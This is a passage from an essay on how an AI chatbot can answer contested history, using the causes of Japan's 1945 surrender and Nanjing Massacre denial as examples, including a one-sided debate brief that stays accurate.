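> Japan surrendered after two atomic bombings and a Soviet attack within four days, on top of a naval blockade and months of firebombing. Historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to change its leaders' minds. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and attacked in Manchuria early the next day. Japan's Supreme War Council met that morning and learned during the meeting that Nagasaki had been bombed. Its six members split evenly over what conditions to demand. Early on 10 August, Emperor Hirohito sided with those who wanted to surrender on one condition, the survival of the imperial throne. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the most weight to the bombs.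 One piece of evidence is the foreign minister's account of a meeting on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, in which the emperor told him that the war had to end. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, because until then Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. The emperor's own statements offer support for both views. His broadcast on 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb. A reliable record of his reasoning from 6 to 10 August could settle much of the dispute, but one may never turn up, since officials burned many papers before the occupation began. Whether the United States was right to use the bombs is a separate, moral question.

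The first paragraph is enough for a reader who wants a quick answer. The second states the documented events without attribution, because the historians on both sides accept them. The third names the people who disagree and gives a reason for each view, so the reader learns more than that the issue is complex. The last paragraph gives no verdict and explains what evidence is missing. In a chatbot, the dates would link to the documents that support them, and each argument would link to the historian's work, such as Frank's *Downfall* or Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy*.

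If the reader then asked which historian is more convincing, the model could give a tentative verdict with its reasons. It should make clear that the verdict is its own and that much of the evidence comes from postwar recollections.

### When some people deny a settled fact

Suppose someone asks whether the Nanjing Massacre really happened. Some Japanese nationalists deny it, but the answer shouldn't present two sides:

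> Yes. After Japanese forces captured Nanjing on 13 December 1937, soldiers killed large numbers of prisoners and civilians and raped many women over the following weeks. Japanese soldiers' diaries, letters by foreigners who stayed in the city, and burial records document this. The number of deaths is disputed. China's official figure is 300,000, the post-war tribunal in Tokyo put it at more than 200,000, and the Japanese historian Ikuhiko Hata estimated about 40,000. The figures differ partly because historians count different areas and periods, and disagree about which captured soldiers to include.

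The answer states the fact first, without attribution. It mentions the disagreement about numbers because it is genuine, and because deniers often use uncertainty about the total to cast doubt on the event. The answer doesn't need to discuss the deniers unless the reader asks about them. If the reader does, the model should describe their main claims accurately and show which records contradict them.

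### When the user wants one side's case

A student preparing for a debate might ask for the best case that the Soviet attack, not the bombs, ended the war. Both companies' rules allow a one-sided answer here. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and OpenAI's bias test doesn't penalise one-sided coverage that the user asked for.

The model could write that Japan had not surrendered after dozens of its cities were destroyed, that its leaders were still waiting for Moscow's help after Hiroshima, and that the Soviet attack ended that hope within hours. It should add one sentence saying that this is Hasegawa's side of a continuing debate and that Asada and Frank disagree, which is enough to keep the student from mistaking the argument for the consensus.

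A model asked to argue one side still can't make false statements. Claiming that Japan's leaders ignored Hiroshima for three days would help the student's case, but it would be false. The foreign minister had asked for a council meeting on 8 August, and it was delayed until the next day only because a member was unavailable. The model can leave out Asada's interpretation of that request, but it can't claim that nobody made the request.

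A model can't honestly argue that the Nanjing Massacre never happened, because any such argument would have to misstate or hide the records. It can still help a student who has to answer deniers in a debate, by attributing each claim to the denier who made it and giving the evidence against it.
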